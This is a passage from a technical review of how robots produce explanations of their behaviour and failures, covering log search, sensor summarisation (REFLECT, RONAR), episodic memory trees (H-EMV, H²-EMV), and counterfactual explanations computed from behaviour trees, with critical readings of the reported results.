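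The demonstration took place in a simulated hospital, where a person blocked a robot's route and the robot took a longer one. The system answered that "a person's hand with blue and white stripes" had likely contributed to the change of route. The camera picture does show an arm in front of the robot.

This is a single run, and the question contained two hints. It began with "Pay attention to camera logs" and then asked whether the robot had met any obstacles, and of what type. Someone who asks "Why did you take so long?" gives neither hint, so the search might return different lines. Also, only timing links the arm to the new route, so the model's "likely" was appropriate.

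A picture might have revealed the glass door in the cup example, but this node would probably not have requested one. A longer path triggers the request, and the robot in that example never found another path.

### Training a model on logs

Developers can also fine-tune the language model, which means training it further on examples of the task, instead of improving the search. Scheltinga and Pek's *Explaining Robot Failures in ROS using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, a 2024 workshop paper, uses simulated runs of TIAGo, a wheeled robot that had to visit a series of waypoints. The runs cover five scenarios, which differ in whether obstacles were on the robot's map and whether it could reach the waypoints. Scheltinga and Pek turned 75 recordings into 900 examples, each with a log, a question and an answer written by GPT-4o.

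Their results were preliminary. They showed GPT-3.5's answers before and after fine-tuning but reported no scores. They judged that the answers after fine-tuning were better formatted and referred to log messages more clearly.

Scheltinga's later Delft thesis used the same number of recordings and examples to train Mistral 7B, a small open model, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the model's original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a small correction BA, so the model uses W + BA. B and A are narrow matrices with far fewer numbers than W, which reduces the computation needed for training. GPT-4o then rewrote the tuned model's answers for experts or non-experts, in three lengths.

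Three language models rated the answers from 1 to 7. For suitability to non-experts, the original answers scored 4.10 and the long non-expert versions 6.12. Accuracy relative to the log was similar across versions, at 6.51 for the originals and between 6.28 and 6.75 for the six rewritten versions. Seventeen people with a robotics background also compared original answers with medium-length expert versions for five questions. They rated the rewritten answer significantly clearer for three questions, and their accuracy ratings did not differ significantly for any question.

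The thesis gives decent evidence that a second model can adapt an explanation to its reader without much loss of accuracy. It doesn't show that fine-tuning helped, because its tests compare rewritten answers with the originals rather than a tuned model with an untuned one. The scores also deserve some caution because GPT-4o wrote the training answers, rewrote the outputs and was one of the judges. No non-experts took part, so only language models rated how well the answers suited non-experts.

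Fine-tuning can teach a model what "recovery behavior" means and what a good answer looks like, but the training logs contain nothing about today's errand. The tuned model still needs today's log in its prompt, and if that log is long, a program still has to choose which lines to include. Scheltinga and Pek's claim that fine-tuning removes the limits set by prompt size and search quality therefore seems too strong.

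### Watching for faults as they happen

*ROS Help Desk* (Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana, 2025) describes an assistant for people repairing a robot. One node monitors /rosout for serious errors. Because some faults produce no log message, another node checks the camera and lidar data directly for problems such as missing frames. When either node detects a problem, a language model investigates with diagnostic tools and can read the robot's code.

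The assistant also searches a store of past errors and their fixes, first by keyword and then by vector similarity. Keyword search helps because error messages often contain exact names, which a general-purpose embedding may not distinguish from similar ones.

The researchers tested ROS Help Desk on seven kinds of fault planted in a simulated robot: dropped, delayed or corrupted data from the lidar or the camera, and a crashed node. It detected all seven. ROSA, the assistant it builds on, found two, although the researchers had asked it directly about errors in the sensor data. The comparison mostly shows the value of a dedicated monitor, since the planted sensor faults resembled the anomalies the monitor was designed to catch.

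The assistant was much better at naming faults than at finding their causes. Over five reports for each fault, it scored 97% for naming the affected topic and 89% for naming the type of error, but 51% for presenting test results that supported a hypothesis. It scored 18% for identifying the true cause, which was the program the researchers used to plant the faults, and zero on this criterion for all three camera faults. Its average over all eight criteria was 68%. Another language model, Claude, marked the more open-ended criteria.

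Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana did not treat identifying the true cause as a main measure, because real robots don't contain programs that plant faults. That is reasonable, but the difference between a symptom and its cause still matters for explanation. To stop the robot, an operator may only need to know that the lidar data are corrupted, but an engineer wants to know what corrupted them.

### What the log leaves out

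Even a perfect search returns only what is in the log, in the words that developers chose. *Robotic Journaling* (Ho, Morrell and colleagues, 2025) studies 536 pages of logs from 151 days of field tests, in which a team from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory sent robots through mines, caves and tunnels. The researchers couldn't interpret the entries until they had met the operators several times and compiled a codebook. For example, "LAMP" in these logs is a location and mapping system, but a language model without the codebook might well explain a LAMP failure as a failed light.

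People can also lose facts when they translate logs. One passage of the field log records a frozen display, high processor use and the crash of a mapping program on the base station. The published plain-language version mentions the frozen display and high processor use but omits the crash.

Logs also record events more often than reasons. In Scheltinga and Pek's example, a TIAGo robot reaches two waypoints but not the third. The simplified log in their paper records that it failed to get a plan, tried a recovery behaviour and gave up. The robot failed because the third waypoint lay inside an obstacle on its map, but these lines don't mention the obstacle. A model that uses only these lines can report that no valid plan existed, but not why.

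The field logs do contain reasons, because human operators added notes to the machine's messages. For example, one operator wrote that a map was messy "maybe because of lidar calibration". Such a note is useful evidence, but it records a person's guess, and a language model that drops the "maybe" presents the guess as a fact.

Finally, log lines seldom show how one event led to another, because that depends on which nodes exchange messages. An obstacle reading, for example, can affect the planner only if it reaches the planner. Language models seem to be weak at identifying these connections. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) reports that 297 of the 300 wrong answers in its tests concerned whether two nodes exchanged messages. ROS has tools that list which nodes publish and subscribe to each topic, so a program can put that list in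 the prompt with the log lines, and the model doesn't have to work out the connections itself.

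## How are sensor data and long histories turned into answers?

Camera images, sounds and the strain on a joint can supply facts that a text log leaves out, but the amount of data makes them hard to use. In *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) recorded a household robot on tasks such as putting a cup in a sink. Even when divided into steps of a fifth of a second, the recording of a task averaged about 1,000 frames, each with camera images, joint positions and the state of the task plan.

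The sensors also run at different rates, so a program has to match joint readings to images. Wang and colleagues pair each image with the reading from each sensor that is closest in time. This is simple and probably good enough for most purposes, though it can miss a knock that starts and ends between two images.

No prompt can hold weeks of sensor data, so a program has to reduce the data to a short text before a language model can answer a question about it. Each reduction can remove or distort evidence of what caused a failure, and the model can use only the text that remains.

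### Explaining a failed task

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) describes a system of the same name that uses colour and depth images, sound and the state of the gripper to work out why a robot failed at a kitchen task.

REFLECT first uses an object detector to label the objects in each image, and depth readings to turn each object into a cloud of points in space. Fixed geometric rules then convert the clouds into eight relations, such as "inside", "on top of" and "near". For example, a pot counts as inside the sink if the two are less than 5 centimetres apart and more than half of the pot's points lie within the sink's outer shape. For objects that change state, such as a tap, another model compares the image with a list of possible states and picks the closest match. The result is a *scene graph*, a network in which the nodes are objects and the links are their relations. To keep the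 graph small, REFLECT includes only the objects in the robot's plan and whatever is related to them, so it would probably leave out a glass door halfway down a corridor.

For sound, the program extracts the segments that are loud enough and gives each one the best-fitting label from a fixed list, such as "something drops". It assigns a label even when the noise isn't on the list.

REFLECT then keeps a frame only if the scene graph has changed, a sound has started or stopped, or the robot has just finished a subgoal (one step of its plan). A template turns each of these *key frames* into a few lines of text with the time, the action, and what the robot saw and heard.

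This is the first stage that uses a language model. For each subgoal, the model receives the observation from the end of that step and outputs yes or no to whether the robot achieved the subgoal. In one example, the robot had to boil water. It filled a pot, picked it up, drove to the stove and, at 00:44, tried to put the pot on a burner. The observation for that moment lists four burners and an empty gripper, and the model output no.

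A "no" indicates an *execution failure*, in which a step went wrong. The program then prompts the model for the cause, using all the key frames up to that point. At 00:36 the gripper was already empty and the sound label was "something drops". The model's explanation was that the robot had dropped the pot on its way to the stove.

If every answer is yes and the task still failed, REFLECT assumes a *planning failure*, in which the robot carried out its plan but the plan was wrong. The model then receives the plan, the goal and the final scene, which in another run had the pot on the fourth burner while the second burner was on. It also receives a prompt stating that the robot is known to have carried out every action successfully. If the model wrongly answered yes to an earlier subgoal, the prompt has introduced another false premise, and the model must find a fault in a plan that may have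 been fine.

Liu and colleagues tested REFLECT on 100 failures planted in a simulated kitchen and 30 that a person acted out by steering a real robot arm. Because they had staged the failures, they knew each root cause, and human judges compared it with REFLECT's explanation. In simulation, where REFLECT received perfect object labels, its explanations were correct for 88.4% of execution failures and 84.2% of planning failures. On the real arm, they were correct for 11 of 16 execution failures (68.8%) and 11 of 14 planning failures (78.6%). Without sound, accuracy on the real execution failures fell to 50%. The language model was GPT-4, so these scores are mainly of historical interest, but a newer model would still depend on what the summary contains.

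In one comparison, Liu and colleagues had the language model write the summary itself from a text version of all the sensor data. The share of correct explanations for execution failures dropped to 55.8% in simulation and 37.5% on the real arm. In one case, the robot had tried to take an egg out of a closed fridge. The model's summary mentioned the attempt and the empty gripper but not the closed fridge, which was the cause. REFLECT's own key frames did include it. The model may have left it out because nothing happened to the fridge, and summaries of events tend to leave out things that don't change.

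REFLECT is better at explaining why a task failed than why the robot acted as it did. It doesn't use the control software's internal values, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is less effective for low-level control failures. For example, it can establish that a pot fell but not why the gripper released it.

### Narrating while the robot works

Wang and colleagues' system, RONAR, describes a robot's behaviour both during and after a task. It uses images, joint readings and the state of the task planner.

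It selects frames mainly by movement. For each frame, the program measures how much the camera image changed and how far the robot's base, head and arm moved. It then standardises each value:

z = (value − mean) / standard deviation

The program adds up the positive values of z. When the sum passes 80, it marks a *key event* and restarts the sum. It also marks a key event whenever the task planner changes state.

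With these settings, RONAR kept about 30 of 1,018 frames. For 62% of the failures, at least one of those frames was within 1.5 seconds of the moment experts had marked. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 5 raised this only to 74% and required 251 frames. The planner's state changes alone reached 57% with 12 frames, so a few labelled events from the robot's own software accounted for most of RONAR's matches with the experts.

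Later frames can show the effects of a missed moment, so the cause can sometimes still be identified. But a robot that stands still moves less than average, so it adds nothing to the sum. The cup robot, stuck in front of the glass door, might have produced no key event until its planner changed state.

For each key event, RONAR produces separate summaries of the surroundings, the joints and motors, and the plan. The plan summary includes the outcome of every earlier step. A language model turns these summaries into a narration in one of three modes. Alert mode covers only what needs the user's attention. Info mode gives a few sentences without numbers, and debug mode includes part names and measurements.

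This last rewriting step can add unsupported claims. In one published example, the narration of a robot opening a microwave includes "no other objects detected nearby, ensuring a clear path". The path may be blocked even if the detector finds nothing, and REFLECT's description of the same moment lists two cabinets. The model also receives its earlier narrations so that it doesn't repeat them, which means an unsupported claim can carry over into later ones.

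Wang and colleagues tested RONAR on 70 runs of a Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm, at four household tasks in a single home. (They report 76 failures, but their breakdown by type adds up to 73.) RONAR explained failures about 11% better than REFLECT, although REFLECT ran without sound because the robot had no microphone. RONAR also did 19% better than a version of itself that used only images.

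One failure shows why the joint readings helped. The robot's extended arm had hit a chair, which the camera image did not show, and most participants in a user study thought the robot couldn't find the sink. RONAR's narration mentioned the extended arm and the risk of an obstruction. Among the 24 participants, those with the narrations found failures faster than those with only the video, with similar or better accuracy. Adding graphs of the raw sensor readings to the video did not make people more accurate.

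RONAR can also condense all the narrations from a run into one paragraph. In the published example, the robot "initially failed to correctly place the cup into the sink" and a user stepped in, but the paragraph doesn't include a reason for the failure. To find the reason, someone has to go back to the individual narrations or the frames they are based on.

### Questions about days or months

People may also ask what a robot did last Tuesday, or when it last handled the milk. Research on such questions predates large language models. Plewnia and Asfour (2025), in *Combining Episodic Memory and LLMs for the Verbalization of Robot Experiences*, trace it to Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, who in 2016 introduced the term *verbalization* for turning a robot's experience into language. Their mobile robot used rules and templates to describe its routes in a style suited to the listener's preferences.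 A year later, Zhu, Perera and colleagues extended the method to a humanoid kitchen robot. It stored its history in three layers, from sensor data up to whole tasks, and answered questions such as "What did you do in the kitchen?" Like the CoBots' operations, these templates covered only what their programmers had foreseen.

Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues (2024), in *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience*, replaced most of the rules with a language model that can move between summaries and details. Their system, H-EMV, arranges the robot's *episodic memory*, its stored and time-indexed history of what it saw and did, as a tree:

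- The lowest level holds raw data, such as images, joint readings, speech and the current action.
- Each of these records has a scene graph above it, much like REFLECT's.
- Programs group the scene graphs into events, and the events into goals.
- Above the goals, a language model groups neighbouring entries that belong together and writes a summary of each group. It then groups the summaries, and continues until one entry covers the robot's whole history.

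The tests included ARMAR-7, a humanoid robot at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Its entries came from a memory system that Peller-Konrad, Kartmann and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Memory System of a Robot Cognitive Architecture*. That system stores sensor data together with symbols such as action names, so not everything in the tree had to be inferred from pictures.

The language model starts each question with only the top entry, which includes its dates and summary. It writes short commands to open an entry, close it, or search the entries beneath it by meaning. For a question about Tuesday's cup, it might open Tuesday, then the afternoon, then the errand, then the events of that errand. If the text at the lowest level doesn't contain the answer, the language model can pass a stored image to a model that answers questions about pictures. Most branches stay closed, which keeps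 the prompt short.

The simulated tests combined up to 100 household episodes, spread over nearly two months. With access to the recorded actions, speech and objects, H-EMV answered 48% of questions correctly for histories of 5 episodes and 34% for histories of 100. Including partly correct answers, the figures were 74% and 62%. The number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) used per question rose only from about 8,500 to 10,400.

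For 50 episodes, giving a model the whole history as text took about a million tokens, far more than H-EMV, and produced 24% correct answers, compared with 37% for H-EMV. A history of 100 episodes did not fit into the prompt. ReMEmbR, which relies on vector retrieval, used few tokens but answered only 5% of questions correctly for 100 episodes. It tended to retrieve single actions, such as picking up a mug, when the question was about a whole task, such as making breakfast. Another language model graded the answers in these simulated tests and agreed with human graders on 88% of a sample.

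The ARMAR-7 test covered 3.3 hours of recordings and 30 questions. The best version of H-EMV answered 43% of the questions correctly and 70% at least partly correctly. Bärmann and colleagues examined 20 wrong or partly wrong answers from a version that used a different language model. Nineteen involved a search error, such as opening an earlier occasion when the robot grasped the milk instead of the last one. Seven involved a fault in the tree, such as a summary that read "performed various actions".

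Unlike the missing fridge door in the REFLECT test, the details behind a summary that vague still exist further down the tree. But nothing in the summary would lead the model to open that branch, so a failed cup errand under "performed various actions" would be very hard to find.

### Learning what to forget

A tree that only grows will eventually fill any disk, so Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, added deletion. Their system, H²-EMV, builds the tree while the robot works and gives each entry an expiry time:

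τ = t<sub>end</sub> + γ Δt

Here t<sub>end</sub> is the end of the period the entry covers, and Δt is the default lifetime for its level, such as 15 minutes for a raw observation or a day for a goal. The factor γ is 1 up to the level of goals and doubles with each level above that, so broad summaries are kept longer than details.

When an entry expires, a language model compares it with a list of rules about what matters and returns a relevance score α, which extends the entry's life by αΔt. A score of 0 deletes the entry, and a score of "inf" keeps it permanently.

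The rules come from users. A user once asked ARMAR-7 which people it had met, and the robot could only answer that it had met at least one human. The user replied that this information would have been important. Later, the robot named the person it had last met and gave the place and date.

In their abstract, Bärmann and colleagues state that H²-EMV maintains accuracy while it reduces memory size by 45% and the computation for each query by 35%. They add that accuracy rises by 70% when users ask about similar events a second time. Their detailed results are less impressive. The 70% is a relative increase, from 20% correct answers to 34%. The savings match a comparison with a version that deletes nothing and builds its tree only when somebody asks a question, and that version was right almost twice as often. These are the results for simulated histories of five episodes, averaged over both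 rounds of questions:

| Version | Entries at the end | Tokens at question time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the tree during work, learns what to delete | 52 | 9,400 | 27% |
| Builds the tree during work, deletes nothing | 132 | 9,100 | 38% |
| Builds the tree when asked, deletes nothing | 95 | 14,600 | 51% |
| Plain list of goals, deletes nothing | not reported | 9,800 | 56% |

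The plain list did best, answering 71% of questions correctly with 25 episodes, compared with 17% for H²-EMV. However, its token use grew to 37,000, and in the earlier H-EMV tests a similar list used many tokens and became less accurate at 100 episodes. On recordings from the real robot, H²-EMV improved from 12% correct (6 of 50) in the first round to 20% (10 of 50) in the second. If partly correct answers count, it scored 48% in the second round, compared with 36% for the version that builds its tree while the robot works and deletes nothing.

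After a deletion, a placeholder keeps the time range and the first line of the old summary. The model that answers questions receives only the time range, because the first line is reserved for the model that writes the higher-level summaries. If the record of the cup errand had been deleted, the robot might still be able to report that it was busy on Tuesday afternoon, and perhaps that it ran errands. It could no longer report how far away the obstacle was, how often it had tried another route or what the camera showed. Nobody could check an earlier explanation of the errand against the record either.

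The feedback also comes too late to help with the question that prompts it, because the user learns that a detail mattered only by asking about it after the robot has deleted it. Even in the second round, H²-EMV had deleted all the low-level detail behind 64% of the questions about the shorter histories. Faults are rare and hard to predict, so it seems safer to keep the records of failed tasks until somebody has investigated them.

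Another conversation with ARMAR-7 closely resembles the cup example. A user asked whether the robot had reached the fridge, and it said no. Asked why not, it said it had never tried. When the user asked both questions together, the robot said that it had stopped before arriving because the navigation was aborted, but that the available history did not document the reason. Bärmann and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the system searching its memory separately for each question. It is unclear from the transcript whether the robot had deleted the reason or never recorded it. Either way, a robot should say when the reason is missing, as this one did in its last answer.

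### Letting rules search the memory

In all the systems above, a language model composes the answer, but the hybrid that Plewnia and Asfour built for ARMAR-7 uses a small language model only to interpret the question. Suppose a user asks, "Which objects did you see in the dishwasher the last time you opened it?" The model matches this to a stored question template and fills in the place and the action. A program then searches backwards through the record of actions for the last time the robot opened the dishwasher, and looks up which objects the robot had recorded there around that time. An answer template turns the list into a sentence.

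If no template fits, a larger model writes a new one, including the search code, and an expert can correct it. Once the template exists, the language model influences which facts go into the answer only through how it matches the question to a template.

Plewnia and Asfour tested 17 types of question on 87 recorded episodes. Their hybrid system answered 53.1% correctly when the language model wrote the definitions alone, and 89.4% after one of the researchers corrected them or wrote new ones. The higher figure therefore depends on help from someone who knows the memory well. The researchers also ran H-EMV's method on 12 of the question types. It answered 5 fully and 2 partly correctly, using an average of 48,200 tokens per question, and had particular trouble with counting. The hybrid answered 4 correctly at the first attempt and 5 more after small corrections, using 418 tokens per question.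 That count excludes writing the definitions, which is done only once.

The reason is easy to see with a question like "How many cups did you move?" Take this invented record of one day:

| Time | Object | Move | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | cup 1 | table to sink | done |
| 09:25 | cup 2 | desk to sink | done |
| 11:40 | cup 1 | sink to cupboard | done |
| 14:05 | cup 3 | desk to sink | failed |
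| 16:30 | cup 4 | table to sink | done |

A summary of the day might read, "I cleared cups from the table and the desk and put one away." That is accurate, but it contains no total. A language model that has only this sentence must guess. If it can open the tree, it has to find every relevant branch and keep count without missing one. A program simply goes through all the records:

COUNT(distinct objects; type = cup, action = move, outcome = done) = 3

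The three are cups 1, 2 and 4. Without the word "distinct", the query would return 4, the number of successful moves. Without the condition on the outcome as well, it would return 5, the number of attempts. Each number answers a slightly different question, and the query shows which one the robot answered. The robot can also list the cups and times so a listener can check the total, as with the CoBots' answers.

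The computed answer is safer, but it can still be wrong. For questions about how often the robot had done something in a given period, the definitions that the language model wrote alone gave correct answers only 33% of the time, compared with 100% after correction. For questions about how many objects of some type were in a place, correction raised accuracy from 10% to 100%. An advantage of the program is that a mistake sits in one piece of code, so correcting it fixes every later answer to that type of question. It is harder to notice when a question has been matched to the wrong type, because the robot then gives an exact answer to a different question. Plewnia and Asfour report that both systems sometimes confused "what", "when" and "where".

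Deletion also affects counting. If H²-EMV had dropped the morning's entries, the same query would return 1 without indicating that anything was missing. The placeholders keep their time ranges, so a program could detect the gap and answer "at least one".

None of the 17 question types covers why the robot did something. For the cup errand, the program could report the abort and count the failed attempts to replan, but it could not give the cause, which is not stated in the log.

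## Can the reason be computed first and only worded by the language model?

A program can compute the reason for a decision if it can read and re-run the structure that made the decision. It follows a fixed rule, much as it does when it counts cups correctly from the records. In this design, an exact method derives the reason, and a language model at most turns the person's question into a formal query and the formal answer into a sentence. A plausible guess about batteries or people in doorways then can't affect the computation, although it can still appear in the sentence.

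### How a behaviour tree decides

Many robots make decisions with a behaviour tree, which suits this purpose well. At regular intervals the software sends a signal, called a *tick*, to the root of the tree, and the nodes pass it down to their children. A node that receives a tick runs and returns one of three results: success, failure or running. The leaves of the tree are conditions, which check something, and actions, which do something. The nodes above them control the order, and the two basic types are these:

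- A *sequence* ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first one that fails or is still running. It succeeds only if all of them succeed.
- A *fallback* also works from left to right, but it stops at the first child that succeeds or is still running. It fails only if all of them fail.

A simple tree for the cup errand might look like this, with the children listed from top to bottom:

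- Fetch the cup (sequence)
  - Reach the kitchen (fallback)
    - Follow the planned path
    - Find another route
  - Pick up the cup
  - Return to the person

On the failed errand, the robot follows the planned path until its lidar detects an obstacle, and the path-following action fails. The fallback then ticks "find another route", which fails after three attempts. Both children of "reach the kitchen" have now failed, so it fails too. The sequence then stops without ticking "pick up the cup".

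In 2021, Han, Giger and colleagues published algorithms that answer questions from a behaviour tree while it runs. As Love, Andriella and Alenyà summarise them in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, the algorithms answer "What are you doing?" with the current node, "Why are you doing this?" with a node above it, and "What is your goal?" with a description of the whole tree or a branch of it. If someone asked the cup robot "why" while it was searching for another route, it would answer that it was trying to reach the kitchen. According to LeMasurier (2024), the method sorts the tree into a goal, subgoals, steps and actions. The robot can therefore give a short answer first and details on request, which users preferred.

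These answers are grounded in the tree, but they give an action's purpose, not its trigger. The method also explains only what the robot is doing, so it can't answer "Why didn't you pick up the cup?" Marfil and colleagues therefore place it on the middle rung of Pearl and Mackenzie's ladder of causation, intervention, not the top one, counterfactuals.

A tree by itself also cannot explain a failure before it occurs, as LeMasurier points out. One remedy is to add nodes that check the robot's assumptions, for instance that a door is open. If an assumption no longer holds, the robot can warn people before the failure occurs.

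### From the tree to a causal model

Love and colleagues answer questions about what didn't happen by converting the tree into a *causal model*, a network in which each value depends on the values that point to it.

| Value in the model | What determines it |
|---|---|
| Whether a node runs | For a first child, whether its parent runs; for a later child, the result of the sibling before it (success in a sequence, failure in a fallback) |
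| Which action a node chooses | Whether the node runs, and the state variables it reads |
| What result a node returns | For a leaf, whether it runs, its chosen action and the variables it reads; for a sequence or fallback, whether it runs and its children's results |
| A state variable | Other state variables, or a node that changes it |

The program builds the links between nodes automatically from the tree. Developers have to specify which variables each leaf reads and changes, which actions it can choose, and how the state variables affect one another. They don't have to describe how a leaf makes its choice, because the program can run the leaf's own code on any input. This is the best reason to think the method is faithful, since the code that made the decision also determines what the decision would have been in other circumstances.

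While the robot works, a recorder stores every change in a state variable and the result of every node that runs, along with any action the node chose. If a variable changes during a tick, the model holds a separate copy of it for each moment, so no effect loops back to its own cause.

A question takes the form

why(A, B)

where A is what happened (the *fact*) and B is what the person expected instead (the *foil*). Both concern the same variable or variables, and they cannot both be true.

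To find the answer, the program uses the *do* operator. Do(X = x) cuts every link that leads into X, sets X to x, and recalculates everything that depends on X. Engineers could run the same kind of experiment on the real robot by repeating the cup errand without the obstacle reading, but the program can run it on the model in a fraction of a second.

The program first restores the recorded state from the moment in question. It then tries every alternative value of every variable that could have influenced the outcome, one at a time. If a change turns A into B, the original value counts as a reason. For the cup, the query is

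why("pick up the cup" did not run, "pick up the cup" ran)

and some of the trials would go as follows:

| Change | Does "pick up the cup" now run? |
|---|---|
| Do(obstacle reading = none) | Yes, because the robot follows its path to the kitchen |
| Do(result of "find another route" = success) | Yes, because the fallback succeeds |
| Do(result of "reach the kitchen" = success) | Yes, because the sequence continues |
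| Do("fetch the cup" runs = false) | No, because nothing in the tree runs |

The first three changes each yield a valid reason. No node in this tree reads the battery level, so the search never tries changing it and cannot return "my battery was low" as an answer.

Sometimes no single change is enough. Suppose a robot may serve tea only if the cup is upright and the water is hot, and neither condition is met. Correcting only one makes no difference, so the program tries pairs of changes and returns both conditions as a joint reason. It stops at the smallest number of changes that works.

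### An example: ending a memory exercise

Love and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that runs a memory exercise. The robot shows a person a series of symbols, and the person has to repeat it. After a wrong answer, the robot ends the task. A caregiver asks why it did that rather than show the series again:

why(decision = end the task, decision = repeat the sequence)

The stored record contains a frustration level of 0.8 for the user, on a scale from 0 to 1, at the moment the node made its choice. The program sets this value to something else, leaves the other inputs alone and runs the node again. At 0.7 or any lower value it tries, the node chooses to repeat the sequence. The formal explanation has two parts:

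- *Reason:* frustration = 0.8
- *Counterfactual:* if frustration ≤ 0.7, then decision = repeat the sequence

In words, the robot ended the task because the user's frustration level was 0.8, and it would have repeated the sequence if the level had been 0.7 or lower. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, which gives a cause and what would have happened otherwise. An engineer can check it for the caregiver by entering 0.7 and seeing whether the node repeats the sequence.

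The answer leaves a small gap between 0.7 and 0.8 because a program can't test every value on a continuous scale. If it tests in steps of 0.1, the robot's real limit might be 0.75, and a reader couldn't tell this from the explanation.

The caregiver can then ask why frustration was 0.8 rather than 0.7. The program treats this as a new query and, if necessary, continues the search in the previous tick. A series of such questions can lead back towards a root cause, but only through variables in the model. In this exercise, a simulation supplies the frustration value. A real robot would have to estimate a person's frustration, and the causal search cannot check whether that estimate is right.

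### A test with a planted cause

Love and colleagues tested the explanations by introducing known causes into a simulated version of the exercise. They ran it with a typical user, changed one attribute of that user and ran it again. They found the first point where the robot behaved differently and asked why it had acted that way rather than as before. An explanation passed if it named the changed attribute, which they call *target recovery*.

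The typical user had attention, memory and reaction speed of 0.8 and no frustration. Each altered user differed in one attribute, with either frustration set to 1 or one of the others set to 0. Fifty runs for each altered user gave 200 comparisons. In four of them the robot's behaviour didn't change, so there was nothing to explain. The causal method identified the altered attribute in all of the other 196, taking about half a second on average with a tree of 33 nodes and a state of 26 variables. On smaller, randomly generated trees, the method also passed in all 687 usable cases.

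The test's design helps explain the perfect score. The program tries every possible change, one at a time, to everything that could have influenced the decision, including the altered attribute. The simulation's rules also matched the model the researchers had supplied. The test is therefore good evidence that the algorithm and its code work, but weaker evidence about a robot in a care home, where developers would have to guess how confusion affects a real person's engagement.

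Long answers also pass this measure more easily. The causal method returned about 10 reasons per question on average and 37 at most, and it passed if the altered attribute was anywhere among them. Each reason is valid in the sense that changing it would have changed the decision, but the list can include reasons such as "because the node above it ran", which is true of almost everything a behaviour tree does. The causal search doesn't select which reason is worth giving. Love and colleagues suggest filtering the list, for example by favouring changes that could plausibly have happened, or using a language model to summarise it.

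### Language models on the same test

Love and colleagues also gave the task to two language models, phi4 and deepseek-r1:32b, which they ran on their own computer. The prompt described the exercise, the tree and the state, including the causal links, and also contained the raw record of the run and examples of correct explanations. The researchers asked for a single reason in one version of the prompt and for several reasons with their counterfactuals in the other.

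| Explainer | Reasons requested | Named the altered attribute | Explanations citing non-existent variables | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal search | all | 100% | 0 of 196 | 0.5 s |
| phi4 | one | 6% | 188 of 190 | 2.3 s |
| phi4 | several | 20% | 161 of 195 | 4.3 s |
| deepseek-r1:32b | one | 45% | 8 of 195 | 14.3 s |
| deepseek-r1:32b | several | 53% | 31 of 179 | 23.8 s |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, because a model limited to one reason can give a valid one and still miss the altered attribute. Love and colleagues therefore also checked the models' reasons against the full list from the causal search. When asked for a single reason, deepseek-r1:32b gave one on that list about 59% of the time, which is better but still poor. It also often named a valid variable with the wrong value.

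Some of the non-existent variables are harmless, such as "UserEngagementLevel" in place of the real "UserEngagement". Others, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", correspond to nothing in the robot's software, yet an explanation based on them would sound as technical as a correct one.

These results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. The two models have only 14 and 32 billion parameters, and each had to do the whole job from one long prompt. Larger models seem much better at the logic of behaviour trees. In *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agents* (2026), trees written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 56 of 60 simulated tasks even with the simplest method tested. With the same method, the smaller Gemma had success rates between 0 and 42% on tasks that involved searching for objects, which require fallback logic. Writing a tree differs from tracing a past decision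 through one, but these figures make it risky to generalise from phi4.

Love and colleagues expect that dividing the work among several language-model agents would improve the results but not remove the errors, because such models inevitably invent some things. Even if they are right, the errors might be rare enough to be acceptable in a household robot. The better argument for the causal search is that each reason comes with a specific change that anyone can test with a re-run. A newer language model might give the right reason just as often, but someone would still need the search or the robot to confirm it.

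### What the causal model has to get right

Love and colleagues think the method's main limitation is that it assumes a deterministic robot and world, in which the same inputs always produce the same result. Their simulated user varied in accuracy and speed, but a stored random seed made every variation repeatable. A real gripper may drop a cup on one attempt and hold it on the next with no recorded difference. For such cases, the model would need probabilities instead of fixed results, and the answer would become something like "a firmer grip would probably have prevented this".

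Errors in what the developers supply are harder to notice. If they forget to list the obstacle reading among the inputs of "follow the planned path", the search never tests that reading. It still reports, correctly, that the robot didn't pick up the cup because it failed to reach the kitchen, but it can't trace the cause any further back, and nothing in the answer shows that a reason is missing. Developers could avoid such omissions by linking every variable to every node, but this greatly increases the number of changes the program has to try.

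The method also depends on a tree that programmers wrote. If one leaf of the tree is a neural policy, and that policy behaves predictably, the program can rerun it on altered inputs to find out which inputs change the choice. But the causal model has no variables for what happens inside the network.

Love and colleagues suggest that a language model could still translate an everyday question into why(A, B) and the formal answer back into ordinary language. Translating the question is difficult because people usually leave out the foil. "Why didn't you bring the cup?" may mean "rather than come back with nothing" or "rather than the glass". If the model picks the wrong foil, the person gets an exact answer to a question they didn't ask, as happens when Plewnia and Asfour's system matches the wrong template.

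### Templates or generated text

The simplest way to word a computed reason is to fill in a template such as "I could not ___ because ___", which a program can do without a language model.

*Templated vs. Generative*, a 2024 study by LeMasurier, Tagliamonte and colleagues, compared templates with generated text as ways for robots to explain failures. The generated explanations came from a framework that puts a behaviour tree, its current state and any violated assumptions into a language model's prompt. The prompt therefore describes the robot's decision structure, but the language model has to work out the reason itself. Love and colleagues report that participants in the user study found the generated explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than the templated ones.

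This is a counterexample to the idea that people always prefer fluent text, although it is only one study and language models have improved since. The study doesn't show which explanations were more faithful, because people's ratings measure plausibility. Templates are laborious to write for a large tree because it may produce many kinds of reason.

### Reasoning with an ontology

Some researchers compute the content of an explanation with an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of things and relations, combined with rules for inferring new facts. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) uses one to compare different runs of the same task. In the laboratory, a robot arm and a person inspected the metal cases of 12 solid-state drives. If the robot wasn't confident about a case, it left that case for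 the person to check. The researchers recorded 18 runs and calculated each run's duration, number of inspections, and "cost", which was the number of times the robot was unsure.

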